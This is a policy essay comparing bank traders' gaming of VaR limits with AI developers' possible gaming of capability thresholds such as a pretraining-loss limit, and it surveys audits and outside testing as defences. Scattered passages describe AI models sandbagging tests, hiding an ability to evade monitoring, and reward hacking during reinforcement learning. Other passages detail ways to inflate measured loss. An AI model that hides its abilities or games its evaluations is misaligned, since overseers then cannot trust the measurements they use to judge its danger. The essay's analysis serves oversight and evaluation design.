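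The third is that loss does not correspond to any particular ability that a tester could check for danger. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A limit of 0.70 would have much the same problem as xAI's 50% limit on dishonesty, because nobody can say how much more dangerous a model becomes when its loss falls from 0.71 to 0.69.

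The fourth is that nobody knows how low loss can go. Part of any text is unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have some loss. A fall from 0.70 to 0.68 removes a fifth of the remaining avoidable loss if that minimum is 0.60, but only a twentieth if it is 0.30.

### Progress that the measure ignores

After pretraining, developers train the model further with reinforcement learning. This can greatly improve the finished model without changing the pretraining loss, because testers measure that loss on the model as it was before this stage.

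Kaplan illustrated the problem with four OpenAI models. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his article, gives each model's approximate loss and its score on the AECI, Anthropic's internal capabilities index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models were almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. OpenAI had trained o1 and o3 to reason through problems before answering. Kaplan found the same pattern at his own company, where three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

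GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models, yet it scored 12 points less than o3. If developers had agreed on a limit of 0.89, they would have had to stop GPT-4.5 but could have released o3. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes this as one of Kaplan's main arguments. But the table also partly supports Pachocki. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, and neither was a reasoning model, so better pretraining probably made a difference.

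This resembles tail-risk stuffing, in which a trader adds risk that VaR does not count. In both cases, the measure hardly changes while the risk or capability it is meant to track grows. However, OpenAI was not evading a limit, since none existed on pretraining loss when it built o3. The growth in capability was also easy to see in other tests and in the product, whereas a trader's hidden loss may not show up for years.

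Kaplan has a stake in the argument, because a common limit would restrict his company, and he relied on its own index. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, offers a more independent test. He studied 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 whose weights anyone can download, which allowed him to measure their losses himself. He then fitted the equation

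$$\text{ECI} = a + bL + ct$$

where ECI is the model's score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, *L* is the loss of its base model (the model as it was after pretraining) and *t* is its release date. The coefficient *c* shows how fast scores rise over time among models with the same loss. Ivanov's estimate was 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. Models with the same loss therefore improved about 52% as fast as the frontier, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%.

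If the same held for the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. It would probably slow it by less, because companies that could no longer improve their pretraining would put more money and staff into reinforcement learning. Ivanov is unsure whether his result applies to the leading companies' models, especially under a limit. Reinforcement learning might also run into diminishing returns without better base models. Larsen and colleagues are uncertain about this too, but find it plausible that today's base models are already good enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

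OpenAI's history suggests that such a limit could have little effect for years. Mowshowitz points out that pretraining loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although OpenAI's models improved enormously. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's loss in 2023 might have stopped GPT-4.5 and little else until GPT-5.3.

Kaplan worries more that a limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. This kind of training rewards whatever scores well, so a model may learn to exploit flaws in the exercises it trains on. Anthropic uses thousands of these exercises and has some evidence that defective ones contributed to recent incidents with its models, according to 凤凰网. If he is right, a limit on loss could make AI more dangerous even if every company obeyed it in good faith, much as a VaR limit can leave a cautious investor with larger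 losses in a crash. Kaplan calls his evidence preliminary and circumstantial, oaoage reports.

Researchers would also keep finding better pretraining methods during a pause, and their company could use all of them at once when the limit rose or the company decided to break it. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) mentions this and the push towards reinforcement learning as two problems with the proposal by Kaplan's rival. At the recent rate, a year's worth of unused methods could cut loss by about 0.16, so the temptation to break the limit would grow the longer it lasted. Larsen and colleagues add that someone could leak or steal the unused methods, and they would prefer a limit that also restricted research on pretraining algorithms.

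### Different tokens and different test text

Loss is an average per token, and developers divide text into tokens differently. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Anthropic's models therefore have a lower loss per token and would look closer to any fixed limit.

Suppose two models predict the same document equally well, and the negative log probabilities add up to 1,170 for each. If one developer splits the document into 1,300 tokens and the other splits it into 1,700, their models have losses of 0.90 and 0.69 per token. The second loss falls inside Pachocki's window.

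A simple remedy is to measure loss per character. If the document has 6,000 characters, both models have a loss of 0.195 per character. Ivanov made a similar adjustment, and OpenAI employees replied to Manheim that doing so would not be hard. Manheim's complaint was partly about fairness, because he thought a good-faith proposal should not leave competitors to explain why the rule needs adjusting.

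Without the adjustment, a developer could raise its reported loss by switching to longer tokens. Dividing the same document into 1,100 tokens would give a loss of 1.06. The developer might also have an honest reason to switch, since processing fewer tokens costs less. OpenAI changed its tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's published curve may not correct for this.

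The choice of test text matters too. OpenAI measured loss on its own unpublished code, and Anthropic used different text and different units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. Ord objected that newer models train on more code, so a test on code could exaggerate their general progress. Ivanov's results suggest this is a minor problem, because he got much the same answer with code, web pages and a mixture of other texts. But single datasets agreed with each other less well than the broad mixtures did, so a developer that could choose one dataset could still gain somewhat by picking a favourable one.

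Larsen and colleagues think that an outside organisation could fairly easily assemble a shared test for all the leading companies. The organisation would have to keep the text secret, because a developer that saw it could leave similar material out of its training data to get a worse score, which would help it stay within a limit on loss. Most benchmarks have the opposite problem, since a developer that sees the questions can train on them to get a better score.

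### A model that never writes the letter Z

A developer could also inflate the loss directly. Larsen and colleagues imagine an extremely capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero. Because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, a single Z in the test text makes the model's loss infinite, so the model would satisfy any limit.

Nobody would believe an infinite loss, but a developer could do the same thing on a smaller scale. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that 0.1% of the tokens in the test are rare symbols, and the developer trains its model to consider them practically impossible, so that each adds 50 more to the total than it otherwise would. The average rises by

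$$0.001 \times 50 = 0.05$$

With a limit of 0.70, a model whose loss was 0.66 before the manipulation would score 0.71 and pass. The developer would give up very little, because the model would still predict the other 99.9% of tokens as well as before.

How much progress this hides depends on how fast loss is falling. At METR's estimate for 2026, it hides

$$\frac{0.05}{0.156\text{ per year}} \approx 0.32\text{ years}$$

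or about four months. At the earlier rate of 0.022 a year, it would have hidden more than two years. The trick also works only once. To hide another four months of progress at the 2026 rate, the developer would have to spoil another 0.1% of tokens, and the pattern would become steadily easier to find.

An auditor could find this version by listing the tokens with the highest losses. A loss of 50 means a probability of about 2 in 10<sup>22</sup>, which no competent model should give to a symbol that appears once per thousand tokens. The rules could also cap the loss counted for any one token. With a cap of 10, the spoiled tokens could add at most 0.01 to the average, which is less than a month of progress at the 2026 rate.

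A developer could instead raise the loss slightly on almost every token. Suppose it adds a step that takes 5% of the probability away from the model's prediction and divides it randomly among all possible tokens. A correct token that would have had a probability of 60% now has 57%. The loss on almost every token rises by about 0.05, because −ln 0.95 is 0.051, so the average rises by as much as in the first example but no single token stands out. The developer can remove the step before training the model further without losing anything.

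This version would show up in the model's calibration instead. A good base model is usually well calibrated, meaning that tokens it gives a 90% chance turn out to be correct about 90% of the time. The altered model could never give any token much more than a 95% chance, so its probabilities would be too low when the next token was obvious. An auditor who compared its predictions with the text would notice.

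Kaplan makes the same general objection without using the example of the letter Z. According to 凤凰网, he thinks companies could easily make their loss look worse, for example by adjusting how they train, without ending up with a weaker model. oaoage reports that the format of the test can also change the measured loss. These small technical choices are probably a more realistic danger than a missing letter, because a company can have a legitimate reason for each one. The spreadsheet that halved VaR at JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office contained a mistake that no investigator showed to be deliberate, and a formatting error that happened to raise a developer's loss could go uncorrected in the same way.

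### How much could auditors catch?

Larsen and colleagues support the proposal even though they think it could be gamed. They expect that somebody would notice flagrant gaming and that developers could then improve the standard. They also compare the proposal with the likely alternative, in which a company promises to write a convincing safety case, a structured argument that its system is safe enough. Critics would at least have something definite to check under a numerical limit, whereas a company can always make its safety case more persuasive.

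Commenters on Manheim's post disagreed about how strong this point is. Zach Stein-Perlman thought it was surely easy to raise loss while only trivially hurting the abilities that matter. Manheim agreed that deliberate sabotage on a known dataset would be simple, but thought pretraining loss was still harder to game than most other plausible measures.

They may both be right, because the answer depends on who measures the loss. If each company tested its own models on its own text and published one number, outsiders could not detect even the thinly spread version. Larsen and colleagues therefore want competent technical auditors to read the training code and the data. The auditors could also train the model a little further to bring out any ability the company had deliberately hidden. If a short period of ordinary training cut the loss by 0.05, the model must already have had most of the ability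 that was missing from the original measurement.

The company's own records would help too. Engineers need to measure loss accurately to know whether a training run is going well, so a developer that distorted the official number would almost certainly keep an accurate one for itself. At JPMorgan, a junior trader recorded the gap between his reported values and the midpoint in a spreadsheet, which became some of the best evidence against him. But auditors can use such records only if the company has to hand them over, and Pachocki did not say who would judge whether a developer had complied.

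Some cases would be hard to judge even with full access. Larsen and colleagues ask what should happen if a company trains its model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in missing words, instead of predicting the next token. Its loss on the standard test might look poor because the model had learned a different task. A company might also use training data that worsened loss in a way further training could not easily undo. Both could be sincere attempts to build a better model. An auditor would have to decide whether the company would have made the same choice without the limit, and the code alone would not show this.

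Deliberate spoiling of the loss measurement looks manageable if an outside body supplies the text, measures loss per character and can inspect the training. But even with these precautions, a developer could follow the rule honestly and still build a much more capable model through reinforcement learning. OpenAI used it to make o3 much more capable than GPT-4o.

### Kaplan's alternative

Kaplan wants to keep pretraining loss as one measure among several. He would also track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Measuring overall ability would have shown the difference between GPT-4o and o3. The other two measures relate more directly to the danger that concerns him most, AI improving itself without human oversight.

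A developer would find it harder to distort several measures at once, especially if improving one made another worse. For example, if a company moved its effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning, its loss would stop falling but its index score would keep rising. Using several measures only helps if the developers also agree what to do when the measures conflict. If a company must stop when any one of them crosses a limit, a single faulty measure could halt it needlessly. Letting the company weigh the measures together would restore much of the discretion that a numerical limit was supposed to remove.

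The additional measures can also be gamed. For example, METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration varied widely depending on how it calculated the capabilities index. A model that is good at evading monitoring might also be good at hiding that ability when tested for it.

Kaplan's approach therefore depends on outsiders who can check the figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plan to give evaluators from several independent organisations about as much access as its own risk assessment teams have. The evaluators would verify its safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures including how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. Kaplan has also offered to share data with OpenAI and other developers.

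METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the closest thing to a trial of this arrangement. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on material Anthropic had redacted. Anthropic redacted heavily, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. Even with access to the redacted evidence, researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained very unsure how to interpret much of it.

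## Where does the comparison between traders and AI developers hold, and where does it fail?

Like traders, AI developers have both a motive and an opportunity to produce a low number. The comparison fails mainly because an underestimate is harder to detect in AI. A bank will usually find out within a year if a desk's VaR is far too low, whereas an AI developer could badly underestimate the chance of a catastrophe and see nothing go wrong for decades. Developers also want high scores on most tests, unlike traders, who never want a high VaR.

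| | Trader with a VaR limit | AI developer with a capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses and runs the measure | A separate risk unit | Usually the developer |
| Who gains from a low number | The trader, through a larger position and bonus | The company, through an earlier or cheaper release |
| What crossing costs | The desk cuts its position or asks for a higher limit | The company adds safeguards, delays a release or, under some policies, halts development |
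| How often someone takes the measure | Every trading day | Before major releases, or every few months |
| Whether outcomes can expose a false number | Usually within a year, if losses are too frequent | Often for the abilities of a released model, almost never for the chance of a catastrophe |

### Who does the measuring

The traders at JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office needed other people to agree to the VaR model they wanted, but an AI developer generally chooses the tests, runs them and interprets the results itself.

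The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three common assessment methods. A developer can compare a new model with an older one that it has already judged safe, test for a particular skill that experts think attackers lack, or simulate much of an attack with and without the model's help. A simulation generally gives better evidence but takes more time and money. A developer therefore has an ordinary commercial reason to stop at a cheaper method, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it did so to save money or to evade a threshold.

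The Forum recommends separating the people who assess a model from those who develop it, as banks do with risk managers and traders. This separation is probably less effective in an AI company. A bank's managers have some reason to support the risk unit because the bank itself may lose money when a trader hides risk, whereas most of the harm from a developer understating a danger would fall on other people. In this respect a developer is more like a bank reporting its own risk to a supervisor than like a trader, and banks short of capital have tended to understate their risk.

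*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that a risk threshold should be specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would agree on whether a model has crossed it. Two analysts with the same positions, price history and method should get the same VaR. AI thresholds often fall short of this standard, but publishing them still helps. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) compared METR's public findings with Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company had already crossed its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Earlier that week, Anthropic had told investors only that it might soon meet the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report.

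VaR is also measured in dollars, so a loss of $2 million is twice a loss of $1 million, whereas AI ability has no natural unit, as Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability*. Test scores can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much. To measure those gaps, a capabilities index assumes a curve relating ability to test scores. On the curve that Epoch AI uses, a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as the same gain as a rise from 88% to 95%. Other curves can fit the data about as well and give different gaps between models. Lewis thinks the choice of curve makes little difference to the broad trend, but a threshold such as "twice as fast" depends on the size of the gaps.

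### What crossing costs

A trader who breaches a limit can quickly sell the position, but a developer who adds safeguards to a model or withdraws it doesn't remove the model's capability, and its successors will normally have that capability too. Each developer therefore crosses a given threshold only once. All the pressure to game the threshold falls on that one decision, and outsiders have no earlier crossings from which to judge the company's honesty.

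The pressure on a company to deny that its model has crossed a capability threshold depends on what the company would then have to do. If it already has the required safeguards, it gains little from a denial. If it would have to stop selling its best model while competitors kept selling theirs, it could lose far more than a trader's bonus.

Limited liability affects both groups. A company worth $1 trillion loses about as much from a disaster that costs society $2 trillion as from one that costs $20 trillion, so its shareholders may care too little about the difference. Armstrong and Brigo's trader has the same attitude to losses. But a trader who ruins a bank keeps his health and probably his savings, whereas the worst AI catastrophes could kill the people who run the company. That should make them more careful, unless they believe a competitor would take the same risk anyway.

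### How long a false number can last

A desk with a correct 99% VaR has about 2.5 exceptions (days when its loss exceeds its VaR) in a 250-day year. A desk with exceptions on 4% of days has about 10. According to the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, a bank with a true rate of 4% has a 97.3% chance of five or more exceptions in a year, which is enough for its supervisor to start asking questions. It has a 54.5% chance of ten or more, while a bank with a correct model has almost no chance of reaching ten.

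Smaller errors are harder to catch. If the true exception rate is 2%, the bank will have fewer than five exceptions in about 44% of years. But each year adds another 250 observations, so a bank that keeps understating its risk becomes easier to identify.

Now suppose that an AI developer puts the chance of its models causing a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 a year. Other industries use limits this strict. In Britain's nuclear industry, as Koessler and colleagues note, a yearly risk above 1 in 10,000 that a plant will kill a member of the public is "unacceptable". If the true chance of an AI catastrophe is 1 in 100, the developer is wrong by a factor of 100, a far larger error than the desk's. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is nevertheless

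$$(1-0.01)^{10} \approx 0.904$$

or about 90%. If the developer's estimate were right, the chance would be 99.9%. Someone who initially thought the two estimates equally likely would still, after ten quiet years, give the higher one a probability of 47.5%. It would take about 300 years to have a 95% chance of seeing even one catastrophe.

Combining the records of several companies helps only a little. If ten companies each had a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe every year, there would still be about a 37% chance that none of them caused one in a decade. Their models would also change during that decade, so an analyst could learn little about the later years from the early ones.

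Banks also have trouble checking estimates of their rarest losses. JPMorgan's Comprehensive Risk Measure, which estimated the loss in the worst year out of a thousand, was almost as hard to check as an estimate of catastrophic risk from AI. But a bank has the advantage that it can at least test the more ordinary part of its risk model against its daily profits and losses.

Counting smaller incidents could give AI developers something similar. If there were typically 100 smaller incidents for every catastrophe, a developer with a 1 in 100 yearly chance of catastrophe should see about ten smaller incidents in a decade. With a 1 in 10,000 chance, it would probably see none. But nobody knows the ratio for AI, and the developer often decides what to record as an incident.

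### Estimates that depend on an argument

Because experience can't confirm a very low estimate, everything depends on the argument behind it. An expert who calculates the probability of a disaster is really giving the probability on the assumption that the calculation is sound, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable*. The full probability *p* also depends on the chance *q* that the argument is flawed. If the risk is *s* when the argument is sound and *f* when it is flawed, then

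$$p = (1-q)\,s + q\,f$$

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the developer's argument contains a serious flaw, and that the yearly risk in that case is 1 in 100. Then

$$p = 0.95 \times 0.0001 + 0.05 \times 0.01 \approx 0.0006$$

which is about 1 in 1,700, or six times the developer's estimate. Most of the risk now comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

The 5% is only an illustration, but serious mistakes are common. Ord and colleagues cite audits that found errors in about 88% of spreadsheets in everyday use, so JPMorgan's faulty VaR spreadsheet was not unusual. Their analysis excludes deliberate fraud, but gaming would make a flaw more likely, especially when an honest estimate would have been just over the limit.

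A second argument helps if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses, which is why METR's review of Claude Opus 4.6 was valuable. METR's agreement would have been worth much less if it had only checked Anthropic's staff survey for arithmetical errors.

### Developers want high scores too

A trader wants a high profit and a low VaR, and can often have both. A developer has more trouble separating useful abilities from dangerous ones. A model that is good at diagnosing failed laboratory experiments is valuable to a drug company and possibly to someone making a weapon. If the developer removed that ability in order to stay under a threshold, it would have a worse product to sell.

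A developer could instead keep the ability in the model and test for it half-heartedly. But once the model is on sale, outsiders can run their own tests, and a large gap between their results and the developer's would be embarrassing. The public never gets to inspect a bank's positions this way. Developers can therefore more easily understate how dangerous a released model is than hide what it can do.

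Outside testing has limits. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it lacks the capacity to test every public model and may publish some results well after release, too late to inform the release decision. AI companies also keep some of the most capable models internal. METR had access to the best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, according to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026). This was a considerable improvement, but outsiders still need a company's permission to test an unreleased model.

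Employees may also object to a misleading result. Many people who assess AI models took the job because they worry about the dangers, and they can complain, resign or talk to the press. In Anthropic's survey about Opus 4.6, some employees at first gave answers inconvenient for the company. But objections don't always change anything, as Iksil's complaint about the valuations at JPMorgan showed. AI employees who own shares in their company also have a financial reason to keep quiet.

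### Tests that wear out

VaR can still measure a desk's risk when the desk becomes ten times larger, but an AI test stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right, a problem called saturation. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks (*When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, 2026).

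Saturation helps a developer stay below a threshold by giving it a good reason to replace the test. The perfect score itself does not help, because on a test of dangerous ability it suggests danger. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, for example, have no reported scores on two older benchmarks, MMLU and MATH-500. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) attributes such gaps partly to saturation but says a developer might also omit a test because of its cost or for strategic reasons. A bank that replaces its VaR model can run the old and new ones side by side, but running an old AI test alongside its replacement reveals very little if every recent model scores 99% on the old one.

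Longer, more open-ended tests are harder to saturate, but their scores can depend on a person's opinion. In Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), METR reported in November 2026 that abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of them, models designed new AI tests, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. If a developer employs the person who judges such a task, it has more discretion over the score than it had with the old test.

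Lewis adds that people design benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time. If newer tests happen to be better at separating strong models, an index can show a change in the pace of progress that comes partly from the tests, even if every developer is honest.

Unlike a trading position, a model may also notice that it is being tested and behave differently, for instance by scoring below its real ability. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) lists this as a way of evading thresholds. A threshold could therefore fail even if everyone at the company wanted an accurate result.

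### Gaming, or a measure that fails without it

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four variants of Goodhart's law, and only the adversarial one requires another party with different goals.

In the regressional variant, a version of a model that does unusually well on a test is probably good, but it has probably been lucky too. Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, each of which really answers 5% of dangerous requests, and a test with a standard error of one percentage point. There is about an 82% chance that at least one version will score below 4%. If the developer picks the version with the lowest score, that version will probably meet a 4% limit even though its true rate is 5%. The developer might do this in good faith, and a second test with new questions would probably reveal the mistake. A developer that knew this and avoided the second test would be gaming the limit.

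Extremal failures occur when a relationship that holds in ordinary cases breaks down in unusual ones. UBS based its thin hedges on past price movements, and prices then fell much further than they had before. Pretraining loss became a worse guide to ability once developers began training models heavily to reason.

In the causal variant, the people who rely on a measure break its link with their goal by acting on the measure. A developer might train its model on questions like those in a refusal test. The score would improve, but the model might behave no better when somebody phrased a request differently.

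The adversarial variant covers deliberate gaming, such as JPMorgan's overly favorable valuations and, more openly, Nvidia's A800 chip. Fines and investigations can deter such gaming, but they would not help with lucky scores, which call for a larger or repeated test.

Manheim and Garrabrant's example of a teacher who changes pupils' marks shows why AI developers are hard to classify. If the teacher relies on the marks himself, the failure is causal, because he has made his own measure useless. If he works for a school that relies on them, the failure is adversarial. A trader is clearly in the second position. An AI developer is in both, because it uses its tests to make its own decisions and to reassure the public. A weak test could therefore be self-deception in the first use and gaming in the second.

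The harm from optimizing a measure depends on how far the measure can depart from the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the crucial factor is the tail of the distribution of that gap, meaning how likely very large gaps are. Depending on the tail, optimizing a measure too hard may stop helping or may do harm. Optimizing for low VaR can do harm because a position with zero VaR can still have an almost unlimited loss. For tests of dangerous AI abilities, nobody has enough data to know how large the gaps can be.

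### Why the unmeasured task suffers

A measure can also do damage by drawing attention away from what it leaves out. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, give the example of teachers paid according to their pupils' test scores, who may work harder on the basic skills tested and spend less time on curiosity or creative thinking. Factory workers paid per item may likewise make more items but let quality fall or neglect their machines.

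In the main version of their model, a worker finds an hour of effort equally hard whichever task he spends it on. If he earns a bonus for one task and nothing extra for the other, he can earn more without working harder by moving time from the second to the first, and he will do so until he spends no time on the second. Therefore, the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the employer should make the rewards for any task that competes with it. In some cases the best contract is a fixed wage, even if the employer can measure part of the work perfectly.

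Suppose an AI company's safety team has 100 days before a release. It can spend them improving the model's score on a refusal test or looking for dangers that no test covers. If the release depends only on the score, the team will be under pressure to spend all 100 days on the score. Raising the required score would increase that pressure. Grok 4.20 may be an example, since its reported results improved on dishonesty, for which xAI had set a limit, and worsened on hijacking, for which it had not.

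The theory applies less directly to tests of dangerous ability, where the developer benefits from a low score. The neglected task is then likely to be the testing, because the thoroughness of the testers' search is hard to measure, while a product team can show exactly how many days were lost to a delay.

Holmstrom and Milgrom propose giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one person and the rest to another, with weaker financial incentives for the second. An AI company that followed this advice would not give its testers a bonus for releasing a model on time. Banks have a similar reason to keep risk managers' pay separate from trading profits.

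*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* applies the same theory to AI agents and adds that the number of things to test grows quickly. An agent with 10 tools, such as a web browser or a payment system, can combine them in 45 pairs, while an agent with 100 tools can combine them in 4,950. If the testing budget grows only in line with the number of tools, each pair gets about a tenth as much testing. The conclusion depends heavily on assuming that a fixed share of the pairs creates new problems. One well-designed test might cover hundreds of pairs, and many combinations may be harmless. But a developer that tests each tool separately could report excellent results and still miss what the agent can do with two of them together.

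## Which defences from banking could protect AI thresholds?

The most useful defences take measurement away from the firm that wants a low number. Outsiders can test every model in the same way, a rule can stop developers from changing a test or threshold when a model is close to the threshold, and resident examiners can see who asked for a change and why. Backtesting, the main check on VaR, transfers less well to AI because it depends on frequent losses. All of these defences have failed at times in banking, and most of the AI versions are still proposals or voluntary arrangements.

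### Backtesting with penalties

Under the Basel Committee's current standard, a bank that uses its own models multiplies its risk estimate by at least 1.5 to find the capital it needs. The multiplier rises with the number of exceptions to the 99% VaR in the past 250 days.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 1.50 |
| 5 | Yellow | 1.70 |
| 6 | Yellow | 1.76 |
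| 7 | Yellow | 1.83 |
| 8 | Yellow | 1.88 |
| 9 | Yellow | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 |

These increases are corrections more than punishments. Five exceptions suggest that losses exceed the bank's VaR on 2% of days, so its "99%" figure is really a 98% one. If daily results follow a bell curve, the ratio of the true 99% loss to the 98% loss is

$$\frac{2.326}{2.054} \approx 1.13$$

which is also the ratio of 1.70 to 1.50. A bank that understates its risk and gets caught therefore ends up with about the capital that an honest bank would have needed all along, and one that escapes notice needs less. For assets with more extreme losses, the correction is too small. In Danielsson and Zhou's data on American shares, the tails are typically fat enough that the 99% loss is about 1.23 times the 98% loss.

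To deter somebody who expects to escape detection most of the time, a penalty has to exceed the gain by a wide margin. If the chance of detection is *q* and the gain is *G*, the penalty *F* must satisfy

$$qF \ge G$$

With a one in four chance of detection, the penalty must be at least four times the gain to deter cheating. Supervisors can go beyond the multiplier, for example by withdrawing approval for a model, but a bank desperate for capital may not care about next year's penalty. That fits the evidence that, in the 2008 crisis, banks short of capital understated their risk the most.

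AI developers can't backtest their estimates of catastrophic risk, but they can backtest more ordinary predictions. Before releasing a model, a developer could publish the scores it expects outsiders to get from the model and how many serious incidents it expects. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies, includes monitoring after release and estimates of when models will reach higher risk tiers. A regulator could require a wider safety margin from a developer whose predictions keep turning out too low, much as the Basel multiplier requires more capital. Current laws in California and the European Union don't penalise poor predictions in this way.

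### A better measure, checked desk by desk

The Basel Committee replaced 99% VaR with 97.5% expected shortfall (ES) as the basis for capital. The change makes little difference when losses follow a bell curve, because the two figures are then almost equal, at 2.33 and 2.34 times the standard deviation. Danielsson and Zhou found the two measures nearly interchangeable in practice too, but found that ES is usually harder to estimate from long price histories. Their formula implies a standard error about 19% larger than VaR's for a typical American share. ES is also harder to backtest, because the tester must compare a predicted average with an average of very few bad days.

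They still give one reason to prefer ES, which is that it is harder to manipulate, although in theory a trader with free use of options can get around an ES limit. A more basic weakness of both measures is that their estimates are imprecise. With 300 days of prices, a VaR estimate of $1 million is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about $0.65 million to $1.49 million, which leaves a lot of room to choose a convenient estimate.

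The same reform introduced tests for each trading desk, so that the bank's overall average can't conceal a bad model. A desk fails if it has more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level or more than 30 at the 97.5% level in a year. The bank must also compare the daily profit or loss that its risk model produces for the desk with the figure from its main pricing systems. If the two do not move closely together, the risk model is probably leaving out something that affects the desk's results. A desk that fails either kind of test has to use a standard formula instead of the bank's own model, which usually means holding more capital.

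There is little evidence yet of how well these tests work, partly because countries have been slow to adopt them. The Basel Committee can't impose its rules, so each country has to write them into its own regulations. In March 2026, American regulators replaced an unpopular 2023 proposal with three new ones (R Street Institute, *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update*, 2026). As of May, the new package had no deadline for banks to comply (Bautzer and Wilkes, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, 2026). Isda, a trade body, calculated that regulators had reduced the extra capital required under the internal-models approach by 59% (Bautzer, *US regulators cut FRTB’s IMA capital hit by 59%, Isda finds*, 2026). The Federal Reserve scheduled a vote on final capital rules for December 10, 2026 (Gayed, *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*, 2026).

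A better measure for AI would be closer to the harm people fear. In an example from METR's template, a model reaches the cyberattack threshold if it can solve, half the time, hacking problems that would take a typical human expert eight hours. That is easier to interpret than a percentage on a quiz, though somebody still has to choose the problems. AI frameworks could also adopt a consequence from the desk tests that they currently lack. If a developer's own cyberattack tests missed an ability that outsiders later found, the developer could lose the right to rely on those tests and have to use an outsider's, while keeping its own tests for biology.

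### The same test for everyone

Supervisors can give every bank the same imaginary portfolio and ask how risky it is. Any difference in their answers must come from the models or the rules that govern them. In one such exercise, published by the Basel Committee in 2013, the highest capital figure for a diversified portfolio was more than twice the lowest. Part of the gap came from supervisors' own decisions, such as setting higher multipliers for some banks.

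The European Union has since made these comparisons a regular exercise, and supervisors there must investigate banks whose results stand out. But European law also requires supervisors to avoid pushing banks towards one preferred method or encouraging herding. That concern is reasonable, since in Danielsson's account similar models worsened the 1998 crisis. Comparing results on common portfolios also can't reveal a mistake that every bank makes, because if all of them understate a risk by 30%, their answers will agree.

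The AI equivalent is a shared set of evaluations that an outside organisation runs on every leading model, with the same tools and effort to draw out each model's abilities. AI has an advantage here because the outsider can test the model itself instead of relying on the company's calculation. Larsen and colleagues have suggested something similar for pretraining loss. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has gone further and called for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, according to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026). The tests would cover biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other national security risks.

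A shared test would make it much harder for one developer to choose a favourable benchmark or to test half-heartedly. It would not help much if the test were poor, and all developers would then be tempted to train their models for that test.

### Should the tests be secret?

American banks and regulators have argued for years about how much a tested firm should know about the test. The Federal Reserve's annual stress test estimates how much large banks would lose in a severe recession, and the result helps determine how much capital they need. The Fed used to describe its models only in outline. Banks complained that they couldn't challenge errors in a model they couldn't see, and that their capital requirements changed unpredictably from year to year. Their trade associations sued the Fed in December 2024.

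On the other hand, a bank that knows the exact formula can fill its books with positions whose risk the formula understates. Banks might also copy the Fed's model and neglect their own, so that they all miss the same risks. The banks have largely got what they wanted. The Federal Reserve Board (2026) finalised changes on September 30 that it said would make the test more transparent and the resulting capital requirements less volatile.

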